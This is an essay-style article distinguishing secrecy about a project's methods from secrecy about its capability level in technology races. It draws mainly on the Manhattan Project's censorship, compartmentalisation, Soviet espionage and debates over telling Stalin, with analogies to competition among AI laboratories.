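# Secrecy of Methods and Secrecy of Capability Levels in Technology Races

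## What a project in a technology race can keep secret

In a technology race, two or more actors compete to be first to build a technology, and being first brings a large advantage. The actors may be states, as in the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, or companies, as in the current competition to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Secrecy is common in such races and can cover two things. Level secrecy conceals that a project exists, how far it has progressed or how fast it is moving. Method secrecy conceals how the project gets its results, such as the engineering behind a bomb or the training recipe behind an AI model. A project may keep both kinds of secret, or only one. After August 1945, for example, it was widely known that the United States had an atomic bomb, but very few people outside its laboratories knew how to make one.

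A project's capability level is what its technology can do at a given date, whether or not outsiders know it. The lead is the distance between the first project and the second, measured in capability or in time. If the first project is ahead by G points of capability and the second advances at r points a year, the second needs G/r years to reach the first project's current level. If G is 4 and r is 2, the lead in time is two years. If the second project doubles its pace, the lead in time falls to one year, though the gap in capability has not changed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, so in hindsight the American lead was about four years. Nobody in Washington could have calculated this in 1945, because nobody there knew how fast the Soviet project was advancing.

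Writers on AI safety value a lead because it gives the leading project time to slow down. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an advocacy essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after leaving the AI company OpenAI, describes a healthy lead as the buffer that gives a country time to get safety right. A post about a *private instance of LessWrong*, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, says that a project with a twelve-month lead has margin for safety work as long as it can keep its progress secret. "Progress" there could mean the project's methods or its capability level. Rivals who learn the methods can start closing the gap at once, while learning only that they are twelve months behind may make them work harder but does not itself reduce the gap. Protecting a lead therefore mostly means protecting methods, and whether to hide the capability level as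 well is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

### Bombs and AI models in outline

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction once enough of it, the critical mass, is in one place. In the 1940s there were two ways to obtain this material. One was enrichment, which means separating uranium-235, less than one per cent of natural uranium, from the far more plentiful uranium-238. The other was making plutonium-239, which hardly occurs in nature, from uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor and then extracting it chemically.

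The simplest bomb, the gun type, shoots one piece of uranium-235 into another so that together they make a critical mass. Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb. An implosion bomb surrounds a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so a core at twice the density needs a quarter of the material. The United States built both types in the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme, and dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki. Most of the project's effort went into the fissile material, as the pseudonymous writer GAA points out in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 essay on what the atomic spies may teach people thinking about AI.

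The AI models that laboratories compete to build are large neural networks. They differ mainly in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means running it on huge quantities of text and tasks while software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The usual public measure of a model's capability level is its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks. The method consists of the choice and preparation of data, the layout of the network, and the order and settings of the training stages. Aschenbrenner calls knowledge of such methods "algorithmic secrets".

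### Existence, progress and pace

Outsiders can learn some parts of a project's capability level without the others: that the project exists, how far it has got, and how fast it is moving. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered himself to Soviet intelligence in 1944, aged nineteen. Half a century later he claimed that he had originally meant only to tell Moscow that the Americans were developing the weapon, which would have revealed just the project's existence. GAA doubts the claim because, according to notes from the Soviet archives, Hall explained at the time that the Soviet Union should also "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", which would reveal the project's position and pace. Hall went on to disclose ways of separating uranium isotopes, which are methods rather than part of the capability level.

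A demonstration shows the minimum a project can do. A project that explodes a bomb, or releases a model that passes a test, may be able to do more. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that the United States had an atomic bomb, but the country continued to conceal how many it held, so part of its level stayed secret. Similarly, part of an AI developer's level stays secret when it publishes benchmark scores for the model it sells while its staff use a stronger one. Pace is the hardest part to observe, because measuring it takes at least two observations, and the last interval may be a poor guide to the next.

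A project can also keep its capability level secret from some groups but not others. The Manhattan Project tried to hide from Germany and Japan, from its Soviet ally, and from Congress and the American public. It failed with the Soviet Union, which received regular reports on the work, while Germany did not know how far the project had advanced.

### Routes, designs, engineering and skill

Methods are more varied. In a discussion with a reader, GAA described the essay's categories of information as abstract, concrete and tacit. Information generally becomes harder to pass from one project to another in that order.

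The most abstract secret is the choice of route. A bomb project had to choose between uranium and plutonium, and, if it chose uranium, between several enrichment processes. A rival who learns which route succeeded can skip the others. Stalin had his programme follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. In AI, the corresponding choice is what to spend money on, and it may already be public. GAA considers the scaling hypothesis, which holds that present techniques will produce transformative AI once the networks are large enough. If that is right, laggards lack hardware and the will to pay for it, and there is no algorithmic equivalent of the implosion bomb for a spy to steal.

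The implosion bomb is the standard example of a design that fits in a few documents but is worth years of work. The Soviet Union received it from two different spies. The second copy made it less likely that the design was American disinformation, which mattered to the leaders of the Soviet project because they had reason to think they would be killed if the first test failed. The design was especially valuable because the Western Allies had bought up the best uranium ore. The Soviet Union's ore was good enough for breeding plutonium, which an implosion bomb could use, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

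A design can also become known without a leak if someone else works it out. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Phillips built nothing, so the episode is weak evidence that his bomb would have worked. By then, bomb material was scarcer than design knowledge. Phillips argued that if a below-average physics student could get as far as he had, the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

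Process engineering is the large body of knowledge needed to build and run the plant. Spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including plant designs for the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. GAA observes that espionage on this scale can convey concrete details as well as ideas. AI development also depends on this kind of knowledge. Gwern Branwen, a writer and one of the firmest believers in scaling, warns anyone trying to replicate such work to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

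Failed attempts are worth keeping secret because a rival who learns of them can avoid the same dead ends. They are also easy to reveal by accident. Five days after Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project with deliberate omissions. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in GAA, thinks the report hinted at approaches that might work and, through its omissions, at some that probably would not. AI laboratories seldom publish their abandoned training runs, but researchers who change employers still know about them.

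Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey, so a spy cannot steal all of it by copying files. For AI, the main example in GAA's essay is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describes doctoral students acquiring it by watching an adviser's face while they pitch ideas. The natural way to transfer tacit knowledge is to move people, which the Soviet Union did with mixed results. George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two spies who escaped to the Soviet Union, were of limited use there because their new colleagues did not trust them. A. Q. Khan was far more successful. He worked in the Dutch civilian nuclear industry, at a plant with lax security, and took what he had learned home to Pakistan's weapons programme. It is unclear how much better the research taste is at the best AI laboratory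 than at the second best. GAA's evidence is a report by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have better taste than beginners, but this is weak evidence about the gap between leading laboratories.

### The exchange that separated levels from methods

The distinction between the two kinds of secrecy comes from a discussion under an essay by GAA, who had concluded that AI espionage probably makes catastrophe more likely. That conclusion is based partly on a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about one another's projects and are close together in the race. Spying tends to produce all three conditions.

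A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* saw a contradiction in the idea that secrecy gives a leader breathing room. A leader has that room only if it knows it leads, and if everyone keeps secrets and nobody spies, nobody knows. Each project would then cautiously assume that the others are at least as far along, put the minimum into safety, and start to consider moves outside the research contest, from commercial dirty tricks to war. The Allies reasoned in much the same way about Germany, then learned in late 1944 that its bomb project was far behind theirs.

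GAA answered that a project can keep its achievements secret, or its techniques, or both. The Manhattan Project concealed both. But it is easy to imagine an AI race in which the techniques are secret but the projects' existence and general level of capability are known. Everyone would then know the size of the leads without spying, and espionage could only shrink those leads and add to the hostility. The reader had also suggested giving up secrecy altogether, which would leave nothing to spy on. GAA rejected this because a project that shares its methods gives up its lead.

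In principle, the answer removes the contradiction, since secret methods preserve the lead and visible levels let the leader know that it has one. But the next comment asked, "How do you arrange for honest and credible disclosure of those things?" The thread contains no reply. A leader that publishes its own level still needs to know the follower's level to tell whether it is ahead, and followers have reasons to exaggerate or stay quiet. Demonstrations are of limited help. A project can prove that it is able to do something by doing it, but no demonstration proves that it is unable to do more, and a leader deciding whether it can safely slow down needs to know the limits of what its rival can do.

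### Four combinations

If either kind of secrecy can occur without the other, there should be real cases of all four combinations, and there are.

| | Methods hidden | Methods visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Level hidden** | The American bomb project before August 1945 | Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme in the 1980s |
| **Level visible** | The American bomb just after August 1945 | AI models published with their weights, training data and code |

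Iraq kept a uranium enrichment programme secret even though its main method was publicly documented. It set up the programme after Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. The programme relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The Manhattan Project had used the process at Oak Ridge, and the United States later declassified most of the technical record because it regarded the technique as obsolete. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, but discovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

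Iraq's programme fits its category less neatly than the table suggests. Anyone could read how the process worked, but Iraq's choice of that process was a secret about method. The secrecy was effective because foreign analysts were not looking for a technique that everyone else had dropped. The open literature also did not make the work quick, and Iraq did not have enough enriched uranium for a bomb when the war ended the programme. "Visible" in the right-hand column means that the documents are available, but an engineer still has to acquire the skill.

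Only a minority of the AI models that developers advertise as open belong in the bottom right corner. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the weights of its OLMo models from 2024 on together with the training data and code, so that others could follow the whole training process. Many developers release only the weights. Anyone can then run the model and measure its capabilities, but the developer keeps the data and much of the method. Those models are closer to the American bomb of late 1945, with the large difference that the public gets a copy.

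### Facts on both sides of the line

Some information concerns both methods and capability levels. The clearest example is feasibility, the fact that a thing can be done at all. It is a fact about a level, since any demonstrated capability reveals it, but it also helps a rival choose a method. Suppose that a rival is considering three routes to a bomb and gives each, independently, a one-in-five chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Then the leader explodes a bomb. If the rival is sure that the leader used one of the three routes, its estimate for each rises to 0.2/0.488, or about 41 per cent. The rival still does not know which route the leader took, but it has about twice as much reason to invest in each. This calculation assumes that the leader's route is on the rival's list. If it is not, the rival learns only that it should keep looking,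 which is still of some use.

The scale of the resources spent is another awkward case, because it shows how seriously a project takes its goal, which bears on its level, and also helps a rival judge what kind of undertaking to plan for. The Smyth Report disclosed the size of the American effort, and officials in Washington disagreed about how much harm that did. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project and allowed the report's release, thought the most advanced technical secrets were the ones worth keeping. His critics thought even the general outline of the programme would save a competitor time. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". In AI, the comparable figures are the number of chips and the cost of a training run. A laboratory that announces them along with a benchmark score lets its rivals estimate the cost of achieving that score.

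A stolen object can also reveal a capability without fully revealing the method behind it. For example, Soviet spies gave their government 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Such a sample proves that somebody can enrich uranium and gives a laboratory something to measure, but it does not describe the plant that made it. Stolen AI model weights would be far more valuable because the thief could run the model and so have the capability itself, but the thief still would not have the method for making the next model.

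In these cases, how far a project has got and how it got there are still different questions, but a single fact can help to answer both. A project therefore cannot label each of its documents "level" or "method" and expect the documents about one to reveal nothing about the other.

### Bostrom's two classifications

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the racing model, had already addressed the same difficulty in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways true information can do harm. He distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard is specific detail, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. He adds that merely demonstrating a bomb's feasibility can encourage others to replicate it.

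Bostrom's distinction between data and ideas matches poorly with the distinction between methods and levels, because it concerns how detailed a piece of information is, and information about either methods or levels can be coarse or fine. For levels, "they have the bomb" is coarse and the number of bombs in the stockpile is fine. For methods, "use plutonium" is coarse and the plant drawings are fine. It is mostly the coarse facts that are hard to classify as one or the other. An engineer learns little about how to build anything from a stockpile figure, and a general learns little about when the enemy will be ready from a valve drawing, but "it can be done" is useful to both of them.

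His other scheme, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), is closer to the one here. It lists things a developer might be open about, including science, source code, data, capabilities and goals. Science, code and data belong to methods, capabilities are levels, and goals are neither. A project can show what its technology does and how it works but conceal what it intends to do with it. This has mattered a good deal in the nuclear case, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can use the same machines to enrich it for bombs. An inspector who knows everything about the plant's output and engineering still has to judge what its owners intend.

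## How the Manhattan Project hid its existence and its methods, 1940–1945

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people, and it cost almost 2 billion dollars, or about 28 billion in today's money. More than four-fifths of that went into plants for making fissile material. Oak Ridge enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Officials couldn't lock a half-mile-long factory in a safe as they could a bomb design, so hiding the project's existence mostly required different tools from hiding its methods. Physicists came up with the first of these tools before the project existed.

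### The embargo on fission papers

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain and then New York, had worried about nuclear explosives since the early 1930s and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. After the Berlin discovery, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, at first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to abide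 by the majority. British physicists also promised support.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia University physics department. They also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A news release had misled them into thinking Americans had already announced the main result, and they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

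On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate of ν, the average number of neutrons that each fission releases. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if at least 1/ν of those neutrons cause another fission. The French put ν between three and four, so between a quarter and a third of the neutrons would have to do so. Szilard and Fermi's group estimated ν at about two, which would require half and looked barely possible. (The true value is about 2.5, so the French result made the task look easier than it was.) The French estimate didn't show physicists elsewhere how to build anything, but it gave them a better reason to think that it could be done. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and Weart thinks the news may have helped to start Soviet work as well.

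The physicists' second attempt at self-censorship worked. In April 1940 an admiral attending the American government's small uranium committee suggested that they censor themselves, since the government would not. Szilard was already doing so. In a letter sent with a manuscript, Szilard (1940) told the editor of the *Physical Review* that someone should consult Washington before it was published, because the subject bore on national defence. He also held back a long paper on nuclear reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to withdraw a thesis that was already in proof.

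Two of the withheld findings concerned the choice of route to a bomb. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbed very few. Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out that a reactor should turn uranium-238 into a new fissile element, later named plutonium, and had asked Szilard whether such speculation could do any harm. In June 1940, however, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published the first step of the process Turner had described. British scientists were among those who protested the publication.

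Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, his subcommittee of the National Research Council circulated them, and he told the editors which to hold. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and "very successful in preventing publication." It was still nominally in force in June 1945. Withholding papers was hardest on young physicists without a reputation. Szilard had proposed paying them extra, and Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates.

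This was almost entirely method secrecy. The physicists hid findings about which routes would work, at a time when no government was building a bomb. Breit also took a small step towards hiding the subject itself. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview with Weart (1975), he recalled describing his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. But the censorship was publicly known. *Time* reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* was so short of material that it came out once a month instead of twice.

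The embargo probably achieved less than Weart suggests. In his view, publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the graphite that Walther Bothe tested in Germany really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any sample Fermi used. The Americans had access to exceptionally pure petroleum coke. The Germans would have learned from a published figure that pure enough graphite works, which was worth knowing, but they would then have had to find or make some.

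### Newspapers, cover names and Congress

After the Army took over in 1942, it had a much larger project to conceal. Its commanders first chose the name "Development of Substitute Materials". Groves, who would soon take charge, thought this would attract attention, so the Army followed its usual practice of naming engineer districts after cities and called the new organisation the Manhattan District, after the location of its first headquarters. The British called their project Tube Alloys, and the reactor physicists in Chicago worked in a "Metallurgical Laboratory". After the first test explosion lit up the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the commander of a nearby air base told reporters that an ammunition dump had blown up. These names and stories protected the capability level by giving curious outsiders a dull explanation for the activity they noticed.

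On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, asking editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or atomic fission. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), the note also covered military uses of heavy water, cyclotrons and radioactive materials. Price had no power to fine anyone, and the note had the obvious weakness of revealing to thousands of newsrooms that the government cared about atomic fission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* recounts that Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge at Hanford, instead asked newspapers to stay silent in exchange for the story when it could be told. He gave it to them on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

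Information about the project still leaked. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a *Cleveland Press* article of 13 March 1944 by a reporter who had come across Los Alamos on holiday. He named the site and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, guessed at the site's population, described workers who never finished the object they were making, and reported rumours of huge explosions. He also repeated a theory that Oppenheimer was building a ray to stop aircraft engines. Groves blocked further coverage and considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. The article revealed a good deal about the project's existence and importance, but nothing that would help anyone build a bomb. Wellerstein finds no sign that Germany or Japan made use of it.

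The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the Army's declassified history, which reports more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, most of them apparently inadvertent, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Price called the bomb the best-kept single secret of the war. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's judgement that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was "something of an 'open secret'" in Washington.

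The project's funding was harder to disguise than its name, because Congress had to appropriate it. The War Department put the money inside larger Army appropriations with uninformative titles. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began to ask about Hanford in June 1943, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. By early 1944 the sums were too large to pass without explanation, so Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February and four senators in June. These men steered the appropriations through without telling the other members what they were voting for. According to Wellerstein's research, cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Groves feared that Congress would cut off the budget or put the project's leaders through lengthy investigations after the war. These fears were unrelated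 to Germany, and level secrecy in this case protected the project from the legislators entitled to stop it.

### One task per worker

Groves protected methods mainly through compartmentalisation, which limited people to the information they needed for their own work. Operators at Oak Ridge kept dials within a set range without knowing what the machines separated. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Compartmentalisation also helped keep capability levels secret, since most workers did not know the product was a bomb and could not reveal it.

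Secrecy caused problems even before the Army took charge. In 1941, the chairman of the American uranium committee received a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible and locked it in his safe. The leading American physicists did not see it, and Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew over that August to find out why nobody had reacted. Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge later stored enriched uranium in quantities that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them this was possible. The Army had to relax its secrecy rule and explain the danger.

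Oppenheimer obtained an exception to compartmentalization for Los Alamos because he thought the scientists there would not solve their problems without discussing them with one another. They held these discussions at a regular colloquium. Compartmentalization was therefore weakest at the laboratory that held the most valuable design knowledge.

### What the silence gave away

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. By early 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army air force. He looked for work on fission in recent foreign journals and found none. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence in America, Britain and Germany meant that physicists there were working on a weapon, and urged him to "build the uranium bomb without delay".

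This was good reasoning. An American review of fission in January 1940 had cited nearly a hundred papers from a single year. A field that active does not normally stop, and if it had reached a dead end, somebody would have published that. The scientists who had made the discoveries had also stopped publishing at about the same time. The embargo was only part of the cause. Smyth says that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any fission papers reached Breit's committee. But the departure of physicists for secret war work pointed towards the same conclusion. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, opens with a line from a television comedy that fits this case, on the need to "keep it a secret that he hath a secret to keep".

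Breit's committee kept the carbon and plutonium results secret, but the drop in published fission papers revealed that the Allies were hiding something. To avoid this, the Allies would have needed to keep publishing fission papers at about the old rate, under the familiar names, with nothing useful in them, but the physicists were busy and nobody seems to have tried.

Flerov's letter is a weak explanation for the Soviet programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear physicists. Moscow therefore had better evidence than the absence of fission papers from journals months before Flerov wrote. Scientific Russia's short piece on his life, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says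 the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because intelligence had by then confirmed the Western work. His letter shows that an outsider without spies or secret documents could infer that a rival project existed. The missing papers could not have shown him how far the Americans had got, and his letter contained no information on methods.

The Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941), an expert opinion from April of that year, reviewed proposals by Soviet physicists in Kharkov, including one to use uranium as an explosive. It treated the practical use of nuclear energy as a distant prospect. Within two years Igor Kurchatov was running a Soviet bomb project. The science had changed little, but the Soviet leadership had learned that two capable governments were spending heavily on it.

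### What the spies carried

Spies gave the Soviet Union information it could not get from journals. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain, began passing information to the Soviets in 1941 while working on the British project. He went to America with the British contingent at the end of 1943, worked first on uranium enrichment and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. The previous section described the offer that Ted Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist, made to Soviet intelligence. Hall did not know that Fuchs was also a spy.

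Their reports covered both the project's methods and its level of capability. Fuchs and Hall both described ways of separating uranium isotopes, and they separately supplied the implosion design. Other agents added information about plutonium and a reactor in Canada. Moscow also learned that the project existed, where its main sites were and how work was going. In June 1945 Fuchs told his courier that a test was about a month away, and after the war ended he reported how fast the plants were producing material. Stalin was thus better informed about the bomb in June 1945 than Truman had been when he became president that April.

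*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the spies at less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees. A rough calculation suggests why keeping them all out was close to hopeless. If each of 130,000 employees independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a spy, the probability that none did would be 0.9999 to the power of 130,000, or about two in a million. If only 1,000 people knew a particular method, the chance that none of them became a spy would be about 90 per cent. This supports compartmentalisation, but it assumes that physicists were no likelier to spy than machine operators. The spies were disproportionately people with access to important work, and the two most valuable worked at the one laboratory that allowed open discussion.

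Nobody caught the Soviet spies in the project in time, partly because the FBI and Army intelligence shared the job and disliked each other. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions and had not been looking primarily for disloyalty. Better policing would not have changed the fact that many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an ally, and a stricter loyalty test would have excluded some of them.

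### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project hid its capability level from Germany and knew very little about Germany's. In April 1940 the American uranium committee heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been set aside for uranium research. Later the Allies learned that the Germans were accumulating heavy water, and according to a review in The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of a use for it except to cause a uranium chain reaction. Both reports were correct, but the Allies could not tell from them how far the Germans had got. Since the Germans had discovered fission and had excellent physicists, the Allies assumed that they might be ahead.

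That assumption shaped the American project. At the end of 1941 its scientific leaders were considering five ways of making fissile material: four for enriching uranium, including centrifuges, and one for making plutonium in reactors, which could use either of two moderators. They recommended pursuing all of the main methods at once, and justified the expense by the danger of a German bomb. The assumption also led Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs to attack the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water and a ferry carrying its stock, killing Norwegian civilians. GAA's reader had warned about such moves outside the research contest.

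In late 1943 Groves created the Alsos mission to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally. The mission followed the Allied armies into Italy and then to Paris, where it questioned Joliot in August 1944. He thought the Germans had made little progress. The decisive evidence came from the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German theorist, which the mission found in Strasbourg in late November. They showed that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Its scientists had not even built a working reactor. In April 1945 the mission found the last German experimental reactor in a cave in Haigerloch, in southern Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction.

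No demonstration can prove that a rival is unable to do more. The Strasbourg papers came fairly close to proving this about Germany, because they included private letters between colleagues who had no reason to deceive one another. Even so, some officials in Washington wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers.

The news changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had been his reason for joining. Almost everyone else carried on. By then the United States had built the plants, and the war with Japan provided another use for the bomb. The news might have mattered more in 1942, when most of the money was still unspent, though the Allies would also have had to believe that Germany would not speed up.

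German physicists made the opposite mistake of believing they were ahead. British officers interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was nuclear. The transcripts have since become evidence in a dispute over whether German scientists had chosen not to give Hitler a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* traces that story to interviews that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker gave the journalist Robert Jungk, who later acknowledged that he had been taken in by it. Whatever the scientists intended, they did not know what the Americans had achieved. Their ignorance may have been the most useful result of American secrecy about capability levels, since a German government that knew a bomb was feasible and two years away would have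 had a strong reason to spend more, though it might still have lacked the industry to catch up.

### Whether to tell Stalin

By 1944 a few people inside the project were asking whether the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb without revealing how to make it. The physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos, argued for this most persistently. He thought the secret could not last because Soviet scientists were good enough to build a bomb themselves, and that an arms race would follow if Stalin found out from the weapon's use that his allies had hidden it from him. He argued that telling Stalin before the bomb was finished, while the three countries were still fighting together, might win enough trust to negotiate international control.

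Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt received him warmly in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park and initialled a short aide-mémoire recording what they had agreed. It rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed", which Bohr had not made, and called for inquiries to ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill distrusted Stalin and valued the partnership with America, which gave Britain a share in a monopoly. A 1943 agreement barred each country from telling a third party anything about the project without the other's consent. The American copy of the aide-mémoire went missing for years because somebody took the code name "Tube Alloys" for a naval matter and filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

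Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who oversaw the project for the government, wrote to Stimson on 30 September 1944 without knowing what the leaders had signed. They thought that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years, and that it would be foolhardy to rely on secrecy for safety. They recommended that, after a demonstration of the bomb, the government disclose the history of its development and everything except "the manufacturing and military details". This is nearly the distinction between capability levels and methods. They then wanted an international office with free exchange of scientific information, and inspectors who could enter laboratories and factories in every country.

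On December 31, 1944, Stimson told Roosevelt that the Soviets were spying on the project but had not yet obtained any real knowledge of it. He disliked keeping the project secret from an ally, but he wanted something in return for frankness and thought it too early to ask.

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck argued for demonstrating the bomb publicly in a desert or on a barren island. They expected Russian scientists to be able to "retrace our steps within a few years" whatever the Americans did to conceal them. They also thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control atomic weapons. A demonstration would have shown everybody the level of American capability while keeping the methods secret. Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists replied that they could think of no technical demonstration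 likely to end the war. Their reply did not address what Franck's group had said about the Soviet Union.

On 31 May, the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had discussed whether to tell the Soviets about it. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of inviting two Russian scientists to watch the test. James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, objected that if the Americans told Stalin anything, even in general terms, he would ask to become a partner. This objection challenged the central assumption of Bohr's proposal, that a government could reveal the bomb's existence without revealing more. Byrnes expected that disclosing its existence would lead to a demand to know how the bomb was made, and that refusing would cause as much resentment as silence.

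The two sides also disagreed about how long a monopoly would last. Groves believed the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. A country with a twenty-year lead has little reason to offer concessions, but if its lead is only three or four years, it has little time to get anything in return for them.

In late June the Interim Committee changed its position and recommended a limited disclosure. If a suitable moment arose at the coming Potsdam conference, Truman should tell Stalin that the Americans had the weapon nearly ready and meant to use it against Japan, but should decline to give details. On 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin after a session that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By Truman's account, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against the Japanese.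 Truman did not say that the weapon was atomic or mention international control.

Stalin's spies had told him of the project years before and had warned him of the test. The risk that opponents of disclosure feared most, alerting a rival, had therefore largely disappeared before they began to argue about it. Byrnes still worried about the next request, while Bohr hoped that candour would earn some trust. Truman's remark was too vague to test either view. It may have done some harm, because Stalin could compare it with what he knew and see how much his ally was leaving out. It is impossible to say whether a fuller and earlier statement would have led to an agreement. Stalin's distrust had many other causes, and he would probably have continued with his own bomb while he negotiated.

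### Who knew what, and when

| | Existence | Progress | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Suspected American research, but had no confirmed knowledge of a bomb project before surrendering in May 1945 | Nothing reliable; its physicists thought they were ahead | What journals had printed by mid-1940 |
| **Soviet Union** | From the second half of 1941, through spies; Flerov inferred it independently in early 1942 | Reports throughout the war; word of the coming test in June 1945 | Enrichment, reactors and plutonium from 1941 onwards; the implosion design in 1945 |
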